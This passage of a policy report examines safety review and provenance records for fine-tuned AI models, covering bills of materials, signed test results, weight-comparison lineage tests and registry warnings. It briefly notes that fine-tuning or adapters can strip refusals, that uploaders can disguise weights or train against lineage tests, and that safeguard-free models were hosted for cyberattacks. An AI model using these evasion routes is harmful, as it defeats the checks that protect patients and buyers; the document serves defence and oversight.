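or 120 team-years, one-twentieth as much. The split is a guess, but the saving doesn't depend much on the details, as long as few derivatives need the full treatment. Most of the remaining cost would fall on companies that sell products in high-stakes fields and can include it in their prices.

### The case against mandatory review

Even if a safety test takes little work, that doesn't settle whether the law should require it. The European Commission and CERRE have both argued against low thresholds that would impose legal duties on ordinary developers or users of AI. For a student or volunteer who publishes a fine-tune in an evening, half a day of testing could be more work than making the model, and the fear of filling in a form wrongly might deter them more than the testing.

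Chae and colleagues' proposed safety card partly answers this objection, because small changes would need only spot checks. The Code also accepts that small companies should have simpler ways to comply. But exempting small companies that modify models altogether would go too far. A three-person firm can sell a clinical model to hundreds of clinics, exposing patients to the same risks as if a large company had sold it.

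Mandatory review could also concentrate the market. A large company can spread the cost of a testing department over many products, and the developer of a popular base model could sell approved derivatives that independent modifiers couldn't afford to match. This is a good reason to make the tests public and have hosts run the basic ones for free. It is a weaker argument against testing in high-stakes fields, where firms must already pay for clinical evidence or legal compliance.

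The most serious objection to requiring review of derivatives is that people would evade it. Malicious actors would ignore the requirement, and it might also encourage honest people to hide what they have made. If naming a base model on Hugging Face brings an obligation to test, developers could easily avoid it by leaving the field blank, which would worsen the records needed to trace flaws.

For this reason, it would be better to require review when a derivative is put to use than when it is published. Anyone could still publish a fine-tune with a statement that nobody had tested it. A company that put it into a product for patients or borrowers would need paired tests of the exact checkpoint, and couldn't get those without knowing the parent. The company would therefore have a reason to prefer derivatives with a complete lineage, and modifiers who wanted customers would have a reason to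 record that lineage. Henderson and colleagues also urged policymakers to focus on overseeing downstream use, though they didn't propose this rule.

Under such a rule, people would still run untested models at home, and some would get bad medical advice from them. Requiring every hobbyist to commission a review probably wouldn't prevent much of this harm, since the same models would circulate on sites that ignored the requirement.

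## What a bill of materials for a derivative would record

A company that wants to rely on tests of a derivative needs to know exactly which checkpoint the tester used and which models it descends from. Software makers already keep this kind of information in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and their origins.

### How an SBOM works for ordinary software

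Most programs contain a lot of code that their makers didn't write. The medical firm's product might include a document viewer bought from another company, and the viewer might use a free image library that volunteers maintain. The firm's SBOM would list both, along with anything the library depends on. It would also record which components depend on which, so that software can map the dependencies several layers deep.

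Suppose a researcher finds that version 2.3 of the image library lets an attacker take over a computer with a malicious picture. A public database gives the flaw a number and lists the library's standard identifier and the affected versions. A hospital that keeps SBOMs for its software can search them for that identifier and might find within minutes that two of its 400 products contain version 2.3. The makers of those products can then publish security advisories in a standard format. One might report that its product is unaffected because it never uses the faulty part of the library. The other might replace version 2.3 with version 2.4 and issue a new SBOM.

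The American cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 other organisations updated the standard contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces a list that another US agency published in 2021, and raises the number of data fields from seven to 17. Nine fields describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, when and with what tool. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, dependencies, hash, and the algorithm used to compute the hash. The hash is one of the new fields, and it helps distinguish files that have the same name and version but different contents.

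The update also says that every new version of a program should have its own SBOM, and that an author who leaves out required information should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. That distinction would be useful for models. The medical firm doesn't know everything in the base model's training data, but it knows exactly what is in its own clinical dialogue and has good reason not to publish it.

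An SBOM can be incomplete, and TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the update doesn't include a way to find out. CISA treats completeness as a separate problem and suggests scanning the finished program for components the author missed.

The update creates no legal duties, but US law already requires an SBOM for some medical devices. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that since March 2023 a company seeking to market a "cyber device" (broadly, one with software that can connect to the internet) has had to give the FDA an SBOM covering the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The FDA may refuse to consider an application with an inadequate SBOM. If the medical firm wants to sell such a product in the United States, it will need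 an SBOM anyway, and adding the model's lineage should take little extra work.

The 2026 list applies to AI software but has no special fields for models. It defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. An adapter's base model fits this definition, but a fully fine-tuned checkpoint runs without its parent, so an author could reasonably leave the parent out. For ordinary code, CISA advises developers who copy from another project to record the copied code as a fork and a dependency. The medical firm could record its parent model the same way, though the list doesn't mention this case.

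### The G7 list for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had already filled part of this gap in May 2026 with a list of minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", also called an AIBOM. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries agreed on the 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, in collaboration with the European Commission. They intend the list to supplement an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
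|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself, and how components relate to each other |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole product, including its parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training, licence and limitations |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The data, its source and how sensitive it is |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
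| Security properties | 4 | Cybersecurity measures, certificates and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, and operational ones such as uptime |

Only a few of these elements matter much for derivatives. One is the model hash, which should identify the checkpoint. But the bill's author may hash the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", which is too loose. Fine-tuning often leaves a model's settings file unchanged, and a hash of that file would then be the same for the original model and the derivative.

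The model producer element can list several companies, including those that originally trained the model and those that fine-tuned it, whereas CISA wants only one producer for each component. Listing every company gives a fuller history, but if the medical firm named itself and the original developer without explaining who did what, a clinic might think the developer had approved the clinical version.

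The training properties cover a model's training from the first run to the latest fine-tuning. They can be filled in with just a link to a model card, which is a weakness because many derivatives have short or automatically generated cards. The dataset elements are more detailed and include how the data was collected and cleaned and whether it contains personal information or medical records. The firm could use them to record how it removed patients' names.

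The G7 list has two places to record a derivative's parent. In the metadata cluster, the dependency relationship can record that one component is "largely derived from" another, which is the link missing from CISA's definition. The model description covers further details of the lineage, along with the model's capabilities and limitations. Its examples include models used for distillation as well as fine-tuning, so the G7 list covers teacher models, which Hugging Face's tags leave out. But software can't easily search for a parent's name inside a general description, and the list has no specific entry for the parent's hash.

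All 50 elements are voluntary. ANSSI, the French agency that took part, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the list to change as AI develops. Morgan Lewis expects more business and government buyers to ask for an SBOM for AI, so some sellers may have to provide one even though the law doesn't require it.

None of the elements records the outcome of a safety review of the exact checkpoint. The closest are security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation, and cybersecurity certificates. An author can also link to a model's system card, which may contain safety results. But a seller could fill in every element without telling the buyer whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, which is understandable because the list was written for cybersecurity. The working group considered an element for how much a system can decide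 on its own but left it out, noting that countries might address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

### A record for the clinical model

The medical firm's record might begin with these G7 elements. The names, dates, hashes and test results are invented, and the hashes are shortened from the usual 64 characters.

| G7 element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Clinical-70B, version 1.0 |
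| Model timestamp | 2 November 2026 |
| Model producer | The medical firm (fine-tuning); the original developer (all earlier training) |
| Model hash | SHA-256 of the weights: 7c1e…94 |
| Model description | Drafts answers for clinic staff; not for emergencies; fine-tuned from Base-70B-Chat |
| Dependency relationship | Largely derived from Base-70B-Chat |
| Training properties | Full fine-tuning on example conversations, one pass |
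| Dataset content | 100 million tokens of clinical dialogue |
| Dataset provenance and sensitivity | Partner clinics; medical records with names removed; text withheld |
| Security metrics | None |

The firm could publish all this without having tested anything. A clinic could use these entries to trace the model's origins, but it couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had changed what the model refuses to do. The clinic needs additional fields to decide which of the base model's safety results still apply to the derivative.

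| Added field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent hash | SHA-256 of the weights: e05b…2d |
| Kind of change | Full fine-tuning; same architecture and tokenizer |
| Configuration tested | The firm's standing instructions, with no filters or search tools |

It also needs the results of each test, with the reviewer, the date and the model that the test covered.

| Test | Parent | Derivative | Reviewer and date | Covers |
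|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of 1,000 harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.1% | Outside laboratory, 20 November 2026 | This checkpoint |
| Answers to 500 harmless requests that sound alarming | 93.0% | 91.8% | Outside laboratory, 20 November 2026 | This checkpoint |
| Dosing errors in 200 answers | Not tested | 3 | The firm's clinicians, 24 November 2026 | This checkpoint |
| Worst-case test of biological weapons knowledge | Below the developer's limit | Not tested | Original developer, March 2026 | Parent only |

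The parent's hash shows whether the laboratory compared the derivative with the version that the firm fine-tuned. The parent's name alone may not identify that version. A merged model would need a hash for each parent, and an adapter would need its own hash and its base model's.

Each test needs its own entry in the last column. The firm has tested refusals on its own checkpoint but relies on the original developer's testing for biological weapons. If the record described the whole model as "reviewed", the clinic couldn't see that the firm had relied on the developer, or judge whether it should have.

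The percentages also need some detail behind them. Suppose the derivative complied with 22 harmful requests that the parent refused, and refused 13 that the parent accepted. Refusals fell by 9 in 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(22 + 13 − 9² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0059

or about 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.3 to 2.1 points. If the firm had set a limit of 3 points before the test, the derivative would pass. The record should therefore include the interval and the limit, or the counts from which a buyer can work out the interval.

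A volunteer who compresses the firm's checkpoint may also copy the checkpoint's record, and the volunteer's page would then seem to report a review of a file that nobody had tested. Software can correct this if each test result includes the hash of the checkpoint tested. The compressed weights have a different hash, so the software can detect the mismatch and change the result's label from "this checkpoint" to "parent only".

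The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) describes a suitable form for these entries, a signed claim that a particular model has a particular property, such as a benchmark score. Claims in software supply chains usually cover what a file is and how it was made, but models also need claims about how they behave. A valid signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be wrong.

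### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A program normally contains an exact copy of a library, so every program that includes version 2.3 of the image library contains its faulty code. A scanner can often find an unlisted library by recognising its code. But full fine-tuning may alter every weight in a model, so a scanner wouldn't find the parent's hash anywhere in the derivative.

Adapters are more like ordinary software because they leave the base model's weights unchanged. An SBOM could accurately list the base model as an intact component with its original hash, but this might falsely reassure a buyer, because training an adapter can remove most of a model's refusals. An unchanged software component can also behave differently in a new program, but a few megabytes of added code don't usually change how an entire library responds to every input.

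Flaws in models are also harder to classify than software bugs. A particular version of a library either contains a bug or doesn't, so an advisory can list a product as affected or not affected. But most flaws in a model's behaviour are statistical. If a base model gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations about a certain drug and its derivative does so in 2%, whether the derivative is "affected" depends on the test, the number of conversations and how much risk the user will accept.

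CISA says people should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if their SBOM doesn't list the affected component. This doesn't work well for models. A derivative may have lost its parent's flaw during fine-tuning, and an unrelated model may have the same flaw because its developer used similar training data. So a match is a reason to test a model, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Searching SBOMs could still save a hospital a lot of work. If three of its 400 products descend from a model with a newly discovered flaw, it can test those three first.

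This depends on someone recording the flaw in a form that software can search for. Security researchers use public numbers to identify software vulnerabilities, but few flaws in models' behaviour have one. If researchers found that Base-70B-Chat gave dangerous advice about a drug when asked in Spanish, they might describe it only in a paper or a blog post. One element of the G7 list links to databases of known vulnerabilities, but that helps only if someone has entered the flaw there.

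Repairs take more work too. A software maker can often replace a faulty library, run its usual tests and release a new version. After a correction to the base model, the medical firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning and then rerun every test marked "this checkpoint" in its record.

### The two main formats

The G7 list doesn't require a particular file format, and CISA recommends that organisations accept any widely used format that works with others. Software makers mainly use two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation introduced SPDX in 2010 to make open-source licences easier to follow, and the security organisation OWASP introduced CycloneDX in 2017, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. Both now cover models and datasets.

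| Part of the record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | A list of ancestors, which can have their own SBOMs | A "descendantOf" link |
| Kind of change | A "tuning_method" value, such as "lora" | A free-text description of the training |
| Training data | A description in the model card, or a separate component | A "trainedOn" link |
| Test results | A metric with a value and confidence interval | A "testedOn" link to the test data, and metrics |
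| Outcome of a review | A separate attestation | A single product-safety category |

SPDX describes a model mainly through links. In the medical firm's record, Clinical-70B would be "descendantOf" Base-70B-Chat and "trainedOn" the clinical dialogue. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists dozens of these links, including "hasEvidence", which could connect the model to a laboratory's report. But SPDX's *AI*, the part of the standard that deals with AI systems, requires only two links, both about licences, so a record could meet its conditions without naming a parent, a dataset or a test.

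SPDX has a field, *safetyRiskAssessment*, for the result of a general safety assessment. It takes one risk category from the EU's method for assessing ordinary products, and these categories differ from those in the AI Act. A clinic can't tell from a single category whether someone tested the fine-tuned checkpoint or only its parent.

CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, gives more specific advice on derivatives. It recommends recording fine-tuning, compression, pruning, adapters and even conversion to another file format as part of a model's "pedigree". It also shows how to list known descendants, although a record can include only those that exist when it is written. In one example, a fictional health company fine-tunes a public medical model on private data, which it can describe in the model's record without publishing.

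Some of the guide's advice is too imprecise for deciding what a derivative can inherit. Its main example of a fine-tuned model names the parent but gives no version or hash, so a reader can't tell which checkpoint the modifier started from. Elsewhere the guide identifies Hugging Face models by commit hash, which is better than a name. But a commit hash identifies a saved state of the whole repository, so it changes even when someone only corrects a spelling mistake in the model card. A review tied to it would then seem out of date even though the weights were the same. The medical firm should use a hash of the weights instead.

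CycloneDX handles test results somewhat better. Its *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model with a word error rate of 3.2% on general English and a confidence interval from 3.0% to 3.5%. The same structure could hold a refusal rate. The example doesn't record who ran the test, when they ran it or how the parent scored, so the firm would have to add those details.

Newer versions of both formats may make this easier. CycloneDX 2.0, due in autumn 2026, is designed to record the method, evidence, date and responsible party for every finding. A supplier's conclusion and an independent auditor's can appear in the same document, even if they conflict. The medical firm could publish its clinicians' results alongside the outside laboratory's, and a clinic could add its own. Ecma International, which standardises CycloneDX, was expected to approve the new version in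 December.

SPDX 3.1 adds a section for safety documents, including those that companies need for medical device software (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). A medical firm could use it to keep its safety documents with its list of components, but the section doesn't test an AI model's refusals. The first candidate version came out in January 2026, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* had not listed a final version by mid-October.

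CycloneDX probably fits the sample record better at present, because it has dedicated fields for the kind of change and for confidence intervals. The format matters less than what people agree to put in it, since a firm can leave the parent's hash and the paired test results out of either format.

### IBM's trial with Granite

IBM has published some of this information for its Granite 4.0 models in a machine-readable file that describes the models and their datasets, using work from both SPDX and CycloneDX. IBM Research calls this a first step. It says Granite doesn't yet have a full bill of materials, which would cover models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance.

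Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind Granite, says that most model cards on Hugging Face are ordinary text files and that "every model provider writes it differently". The structured file lets a company compare models automatically and check that the ones it uses meet its own policies. IBM can also generate the written model cards from the same data instead of preparing them by hand.

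Granite is an easy case, however. IBM already ranked first on Stanford University's index of how transparent AI developers are, and Jain says the company already has most of the information needed for a full bill of materials. The trial is good evidence that a large developer can produce such a record for its own models, but much weaker evidence that the people who make derivatives will do the same. Someone who merges two models may not know what data went into either.

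In October 2026, SPDX listed a tool called Pitloom, which automatically extracts information from common types of model file and turns it into an SPDX record. A tool like this could fill in some basic entries in the medical firm's record, but the firm would still have to identify the parent checkpoint and run the tests.

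## Checking and using those records in a model registry

Suppose the medical firm publishes Clinical-70B on Hugging Face, together with its bill of materials and test results. A clinic that finds the model there has only the firm's word that these records are accurate. The registry could check who wrote the record, whether the model descends from the parent the firm names, and which checkpoint each test covers. If someone later finds a flaw in the base model, the registry could also pass on a warning.

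### Signing the upload

The firm generates the record, partly with automatic tools. It then signs the record and the hashes of the weights with a private key, a number that only the firm knows. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since.

A model with 70 billion parameters comes in dozens of files, so the firm would hash each file and sign the list of hashes. At 1 GB per second, hashing all 140 GB takes less than two and a half minutes. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues point out in *TAIBOM* that signing petabytes of training data would be much harder, and they suggest hashing samples instead. The firm's clinical dialogue takes up less than a gigabyte, so the firm can sign all of it.

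Hugging Face already displays a hash for each large file. But that hash offers little protection if someone breaks into Hugging Face, because an intruder who replaced the weights could replace the hash too. Stokel-Walker notes that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026. An intruder could not forge the firm's signature without its private key, as long as the clinic got the public key from somewhere other than the hacked page.

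Tools for signing already exist, so a registry would mainly have to check the signature on every upload and link each key to an organisation whose identity it has confirmed. An anonymous volunteer could still sign, but the signature would show only that several uploads came from the same person.

### Naming the parent by hash

The record includes the hash of Base-70B-Chat. The registry can look up that hash among the files it hosts to identify which version the firm claims to have used.

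Recording a parent model's hash doesn't show that the new model was made from that parent. Changing one bit of a file changes about half of the 256 bits in its hash, in no predictable pattern, so the hash of Clinical-70B is no closer to its parent's hash than to an unrelated model's. Anyone can copy a hash from a public page, so the firm could have started from a model whose licence forbids medical use and recorded the hash of a more reputable model instead.

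A hash can also fail to match when the weights are the same. Saving them in another format, or splitting them across a different number of files, changes the hashes. Registries could avoid this by agreeing to hash the weights themselves in a standard order.

### Checking descent from the weights

To check a claim of descent, the registry has to compare the weights. Fine-tuning usually moves them only slightly, so a child's weights stay close to its parent's. The registry can take the weights at the same n positions in each model and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. For unrelated models, the result typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, or 0.0014 for half a million weights.

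*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a public tool that works partly in this way. The tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, always from the same positions. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

High similarity doesn't show which model came first, because the cosine is the same in either order. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a third related model. Suppose a law firm has also fine-tuned Base-70B-Chat. Measured from the base model, the clinical and legal models usually lie in almost unrelated directions, so the cosine between them is near zero. Measured from the clinical model, the base and legal models lie in more similar directions, because the way to the legal model leads back towards the base. If the two fine-tunes moved the weights equally far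 and at right angles, the angle measured from the clinical model is 45° and the cosine is 0.71. Of the base and clinical models, the one with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

This rule picked the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions in tests on 176 checkpoints from 16 families. It should work less well for a lightly trained model. If the legal fine-tune moved the weights ten times as far as the clinical one, the cosine measured from the clinical model falls from 0.71 to about 0.10, and a slight overlap between the two directions could reverse the answer. The registry could then choose another lightly trained model for the comparison. It also has upload dates, which will often show which model came first.

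### A test that also uses the models' answers

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined weights with behaviour in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, published in January. To test whether a child C descends from a parent P, they build an artificial third model with weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

where θ₀ is the starting point of the parent's own training. This third model is meant to hold what fine-tuning changed or removed. If the claim is true, what the child kept and what the third model holds should together match what the parent knows.

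For language models, the researchers put 300 questions to all three models, five times each, and turned the answers into lists of numbers. A small network trained on known families combined the child's list with the third model's and measured how closely the result matched the parent's. In one family of image classifiers, scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for true parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 therefore separated related from unrelated models, and a threshold of 0.7 identified direct parents.

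The method found 97% of true links among derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. An earlier method found 80% and wrongly accepted 33%. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-1.5B and for 20 models from four other families.

It has several weaknesses:

- **Distillation.** The researchers distilled stolen image classifiers into smaller networks of a different design, then distilled those back into the original design for testing. They detected 76% of the best students but only 36% of the worst.
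- **Pruning.** Deleting many of a language model's weights made its descent much harder to detect, although deleting half also badly damaged the model.
- **Skipped generations.** Scores fall with each generation. For language models, the researchers used siblings as stand-ins for grandparents, so the evidence on longer chains is thin.
- **Training against the test.** Someone who knew the questions could fine-tune a model to give another family's answers. Using new questions would largely prevent this.

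Each check also requires 4,500 answers from three models, which takes far more computation than comparing samples of the weights. A registry might run it only in disputed cases.

### How often the tests are wrong

The comparison includes two more tests. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses only the models' weights, after removing patterns that training also produces in unrelated models. Li and colleagues also reran an older test that uses only the models' answers. The counts in its row are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

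| Test | Models | True links found | False links accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B derivatives | 97% | 2% |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 15 public models, 8 possible parents | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Answers only, rerun by Li and colleagues | Derivatives in 16 families | 146 of 160 | 1 of 2,400 |
| Thakur and Khoury | Public Llama 2 models | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 |

The perfect scores come from small samples. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%.

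At the scale of Hugging Face, even a test with low error rates would flag many honest uploaders. Suppose the registry checks 100,000 uploads that name a parent, and 1,000 of the claims are false. At the rates in the first row, it would flag 980 of the false claims and 2,970 of the 99,000 true ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged claims would be true. If it flagged a claim only when a second, independent test agreed, it would flag about 960 false claims and 89 true ones. Two tests that both examine the weights probably aren't independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

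A wrong accusation of copying can do lasting damage. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied copying, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore designed their tool to give no firm verdict when the evidence is weak and to show how similar unrelated models normally are. A registry should do the same and ask the uploader for an explanation before it puts a warning on the page.

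### Merged and distilled models

A merged model has at least two parents, so a test that looks for a single best match can miss one. Averaging keeps the same proportions at every position in the weights. If a merge is 60% Clinical-70B and 40% storytelling model, each sampled weight y is approximately

y = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the parents' weights at that position. With half a million such equations, software can work out the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered one published recipe to within 0.011, even though that merge had also randomly dropped some of the changes.

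Fine-tuning a merged model makes the merge harder to detect. On the tool's scale, an exact merge scores near 1 and a fine-tuned merge scores about 0.4. The tool requires a score of 0.30 to identify a merge, and an ordinary fine-tune wrongly tested as one can reach 0.25. The customer-service company's model, a fine-tuned merge, would be close to that threshold.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that lists a model's possible relatives instead of picking one parent. In a test with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 names on average.

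These methods can only find parents that the registry has on file. The *modelDNA* tool comes with data on 37 foundation models, so it would not identify Clinical-70B as another model's parent. Its fingerprints take up about 1.5 MB each, so storing one for each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would take about 4.5 TB, which is trivial for a company that already stores the models.

Thakur and Khoury's test treats distilled models as unrelated to their teachers. That is correct in a dispute over copied weights, but it doesn't help trace unwanted behavior that a model learned from its teacher. Tests that compare models' answers might be better at finding these links. *Stemma* (2026) includes distilled models in its benchmark and measures how many links a test finds when it is allowed to wrongly link at most 1% of unrelated pairs. For now, a registry would mostly have to rely on developers to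 name the teacher models they used.

### Why integrity passes down and safety does not

TAIBOM, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, is a British proposal for connecting signed records into a chain. Datasets go into a data pack. The data pack and the training code produce a trained system and its weights. The weights, their settings and the code that runs them make up the finished product. Each item has a version and a signed hash, and points to the items that went into it.

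Software can then apply a simple rule to claims of integrity:

intact(item) = the item matches its signed hash, and everything it was made from is intact

If someone alters one file of the firm's clinical dialogue after signing, that file no longer matches its hash. The data pack then fails the check, and so do the weights and the product. If every item passes, the clinic knows it has the files the firm signed. The rule works regardless of what training did to the model, because it only tests whether the files have changed.

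A similar rule would not work for safety, because a child model can be unsafe even if its parent is safe and all the records are intact. If the pass mark for refusals were 70%, the results from Seth and colleagues would mean that Llama-3.2-3B and its mathematics fine-tune pass, but its code fine-tune, at 13.6%, fails. Both fine-tunes could have valid signatures all the way back to the same parent, so the rule would wrongly treat the code fine-tune as safe.

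The rule would still fail if it included the kind of training, because training a Qwen model on code hardly changed its refusal rate, so someone has to test the fine-tuned model itself. Safronov and colleagues stress that "trusted" in their framework does not mean secure. Their framework also depends on honest signers, whereas comparing weights doesn't rely on the firm's account.

### Showing a review status

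Hugging Face already lets users see the results of safety scans by its partner Protect AI before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. But those scans look in the files for malicious code that could harm the user's computer, so a model that can generate instructions for making a poison could still pass.

A registry could also show the firm's label for each behavioural test ("this checkpoint", "parent only" or "not tested") and correct it automatically by comparing hashes. If the weights don't clearly show that the model descends from its claimed parent, the label could read "parent unconfirmed".

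### Getting a warning to the grandchildren

Suppose a laboratory discovers that Base-70B-Chat gives dangerous advice about a common drug when users ask in Spanish. The laboratory publishes a signed warning with the base model's hash, the test questions and the failure rate. If the questions could help people exploit the flaw, it might first send them only to the owners of affected models, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

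The registry finds every record that names this hash as a parent. It marks those models "ancestor has a known flaw, not yet tested" and notifies their owners. It then repeats the search with each of their hashes until it finds no more descendants. It keeps a list of the models it has already reached, so that a merged model with several affected parents receives only one warning.

The owners run the test and publish the results. In this invented example, the storytelling model is also a fine-tune of Base-70B-Chat.

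| Model | Relation to Base-70B-Chat | Dangerous answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Base-70B-Chat | – | 50 |
| Clinical-70B | Child | 4 |
| Compressed copy of Clinical-70B | Grandchild | 6 |
| Storytelling model | Child | 48 |
| Merge of Clinical-70B and the storytelling model | Grandchild | 27 |
| Customer-service model | Great-grandchild | 31 |

Clinical training removed most of the flaw, but merging brought much of it back. If the registry had stopped sending warnings once Clinical-70B did well, they might not have reached the merged model or the customer-service model. A good result should lower the priority of testing a model's descendants, but the registry should still send them the warning.

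A missing record would stop a warning from reaching models further down the chain. If each link has an independent 80% chance of being on record, a warning reaches 64% of grandchildren and 51% of great-grandchildren. The real chance may be lower than 80%. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parentage, though some of those are originals with no parent to document. The registry could fill many gaps by comparing the flawed base model's weights directly with those of every model of the right shape, which doesn't require the links in between.

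Hugging Face's tags already supply part of the family tree, and TAIBOM can trace a known flaw in a software library to the models trained with it. A registry's operator would have to build the rest, including a public list of flaws in models' behaviour. Safronov and colleagues leave open how to withdraw trust from an item after a problem is found. The operator also can't see private copies. To learn of a flaw, clinics that bought the firm's product would need either the firm to tell them or software that regularly checks their models' hashes against the list.

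### Why anyone would supply or demand the records

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June memo from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) ask what would make suppliers produce bills of materials for AI. Friedman previously led the US government's work on software bills of materials (SBOMs). The two see a standoff in which buyers don't know what to ask for and toolmakers don't know what to build. They think the G7 list can't serve as a baseline because it is voluntary and some of its elements are too open-ended.

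On the supply side, they want developers, buyers, researchers and governments to agree on a shorter list. They propose starting with a list that includes a model's lineage, which they call critical for tracing new risks but hard to document after merging or extensive retraining. Like CISA, they want suppliers to state what they don't know or won't disclose.

Buyers could start before that list exists by writing contracts that require a supplier to keep an inventory of its models and data good enough to show quickly whether a new flaw affects its product. The memo's model legislation would give officials 540 days to settle the minimum contents and another 180 to write them into government contracts, or about two years in all.

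The paper argues that an agreed list of records and buyers who demand those records are both necessary. The list could have little practical effect if no buyers demanded the records, but without it, each buyer might demand a different record, and suppliers would probably oppose all of these demands. Suppliers would also have little reason to keep good inventories if buyers relied on them to vouch for inventories that nobody else saw.

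Contracts would help the clinic more than any check by the registry. If the firm's record named the wrong parent, the clinic could treat the error as a breach of contract. But a volunteer who gives a model away has no contract with anyone, so pressure to provide records would have to come from companies that refuse to build on models without them. According to the memo, a list of components also can't capture how a system behaves, so buyers worried about safety drift would need to ask for test results as well.

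### What the host does now

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily break this rule, because a model that doesn't refuse requests has many uses. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face acknowledges that assessing the risks of models takes deeper analysis than assessing those of static content. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, the company can also act case by case on models outside the listed categories, under a clause that sets no criteria, process or notice requirements.

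Enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker found on 11 November that the site still offered another GLM-5.3 model without safeguards from the same person, to users who accepted a page of conditions. Another uploader's version was also still available, even though its makers said they had built it for offensive cybersecurity and tested it by writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and not others.

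The problem extends beyond cyberattacks to image tools. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. A host that struggles to remove models named for their purpose is unlikely to judge subtle safety drift well. Comparing hashes and weights is a more realistic job for the host because it needs much less judgement.

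Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, and promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). On 4 December the companies were still aiming to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

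Nvidia could easily afford the checks, but it has published more than 500 models on the site and would be displaying their safety results beside its competitors'. Outside laboratories should therefore run and sign the important tests, and the registry should publish how it checks which model another was built from, so that others can repeat the check.

### Objections

People can lie in a signed record, and a skilled person can also disguise a model's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that researchers have defeated fingerprints that once seemed robust, and they recommend combining several kinds of evidence to make evasion harder. Many wrong records probably contain careless mistakes rather than lies, though, and a simple comparison of weights would catch a good share of those mistakes. A company that deliberately disguises its model's parent also takes a legal risk when it sells the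 model.

Stricter rules could drive uploaders to other sites. After Civitai announced its ban on models of real people, users moved thousands of these models to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. A label gives people less reason to leave than a ban does, but someone whose model would get an unflattering label might still leave. Keeping signed records in a shared public database, rather than only on Hugging Face, would limit the damage. A file's hash is the same on every site, so a clinic could download a model from any of them and use the hash to look up its tests and warnings.

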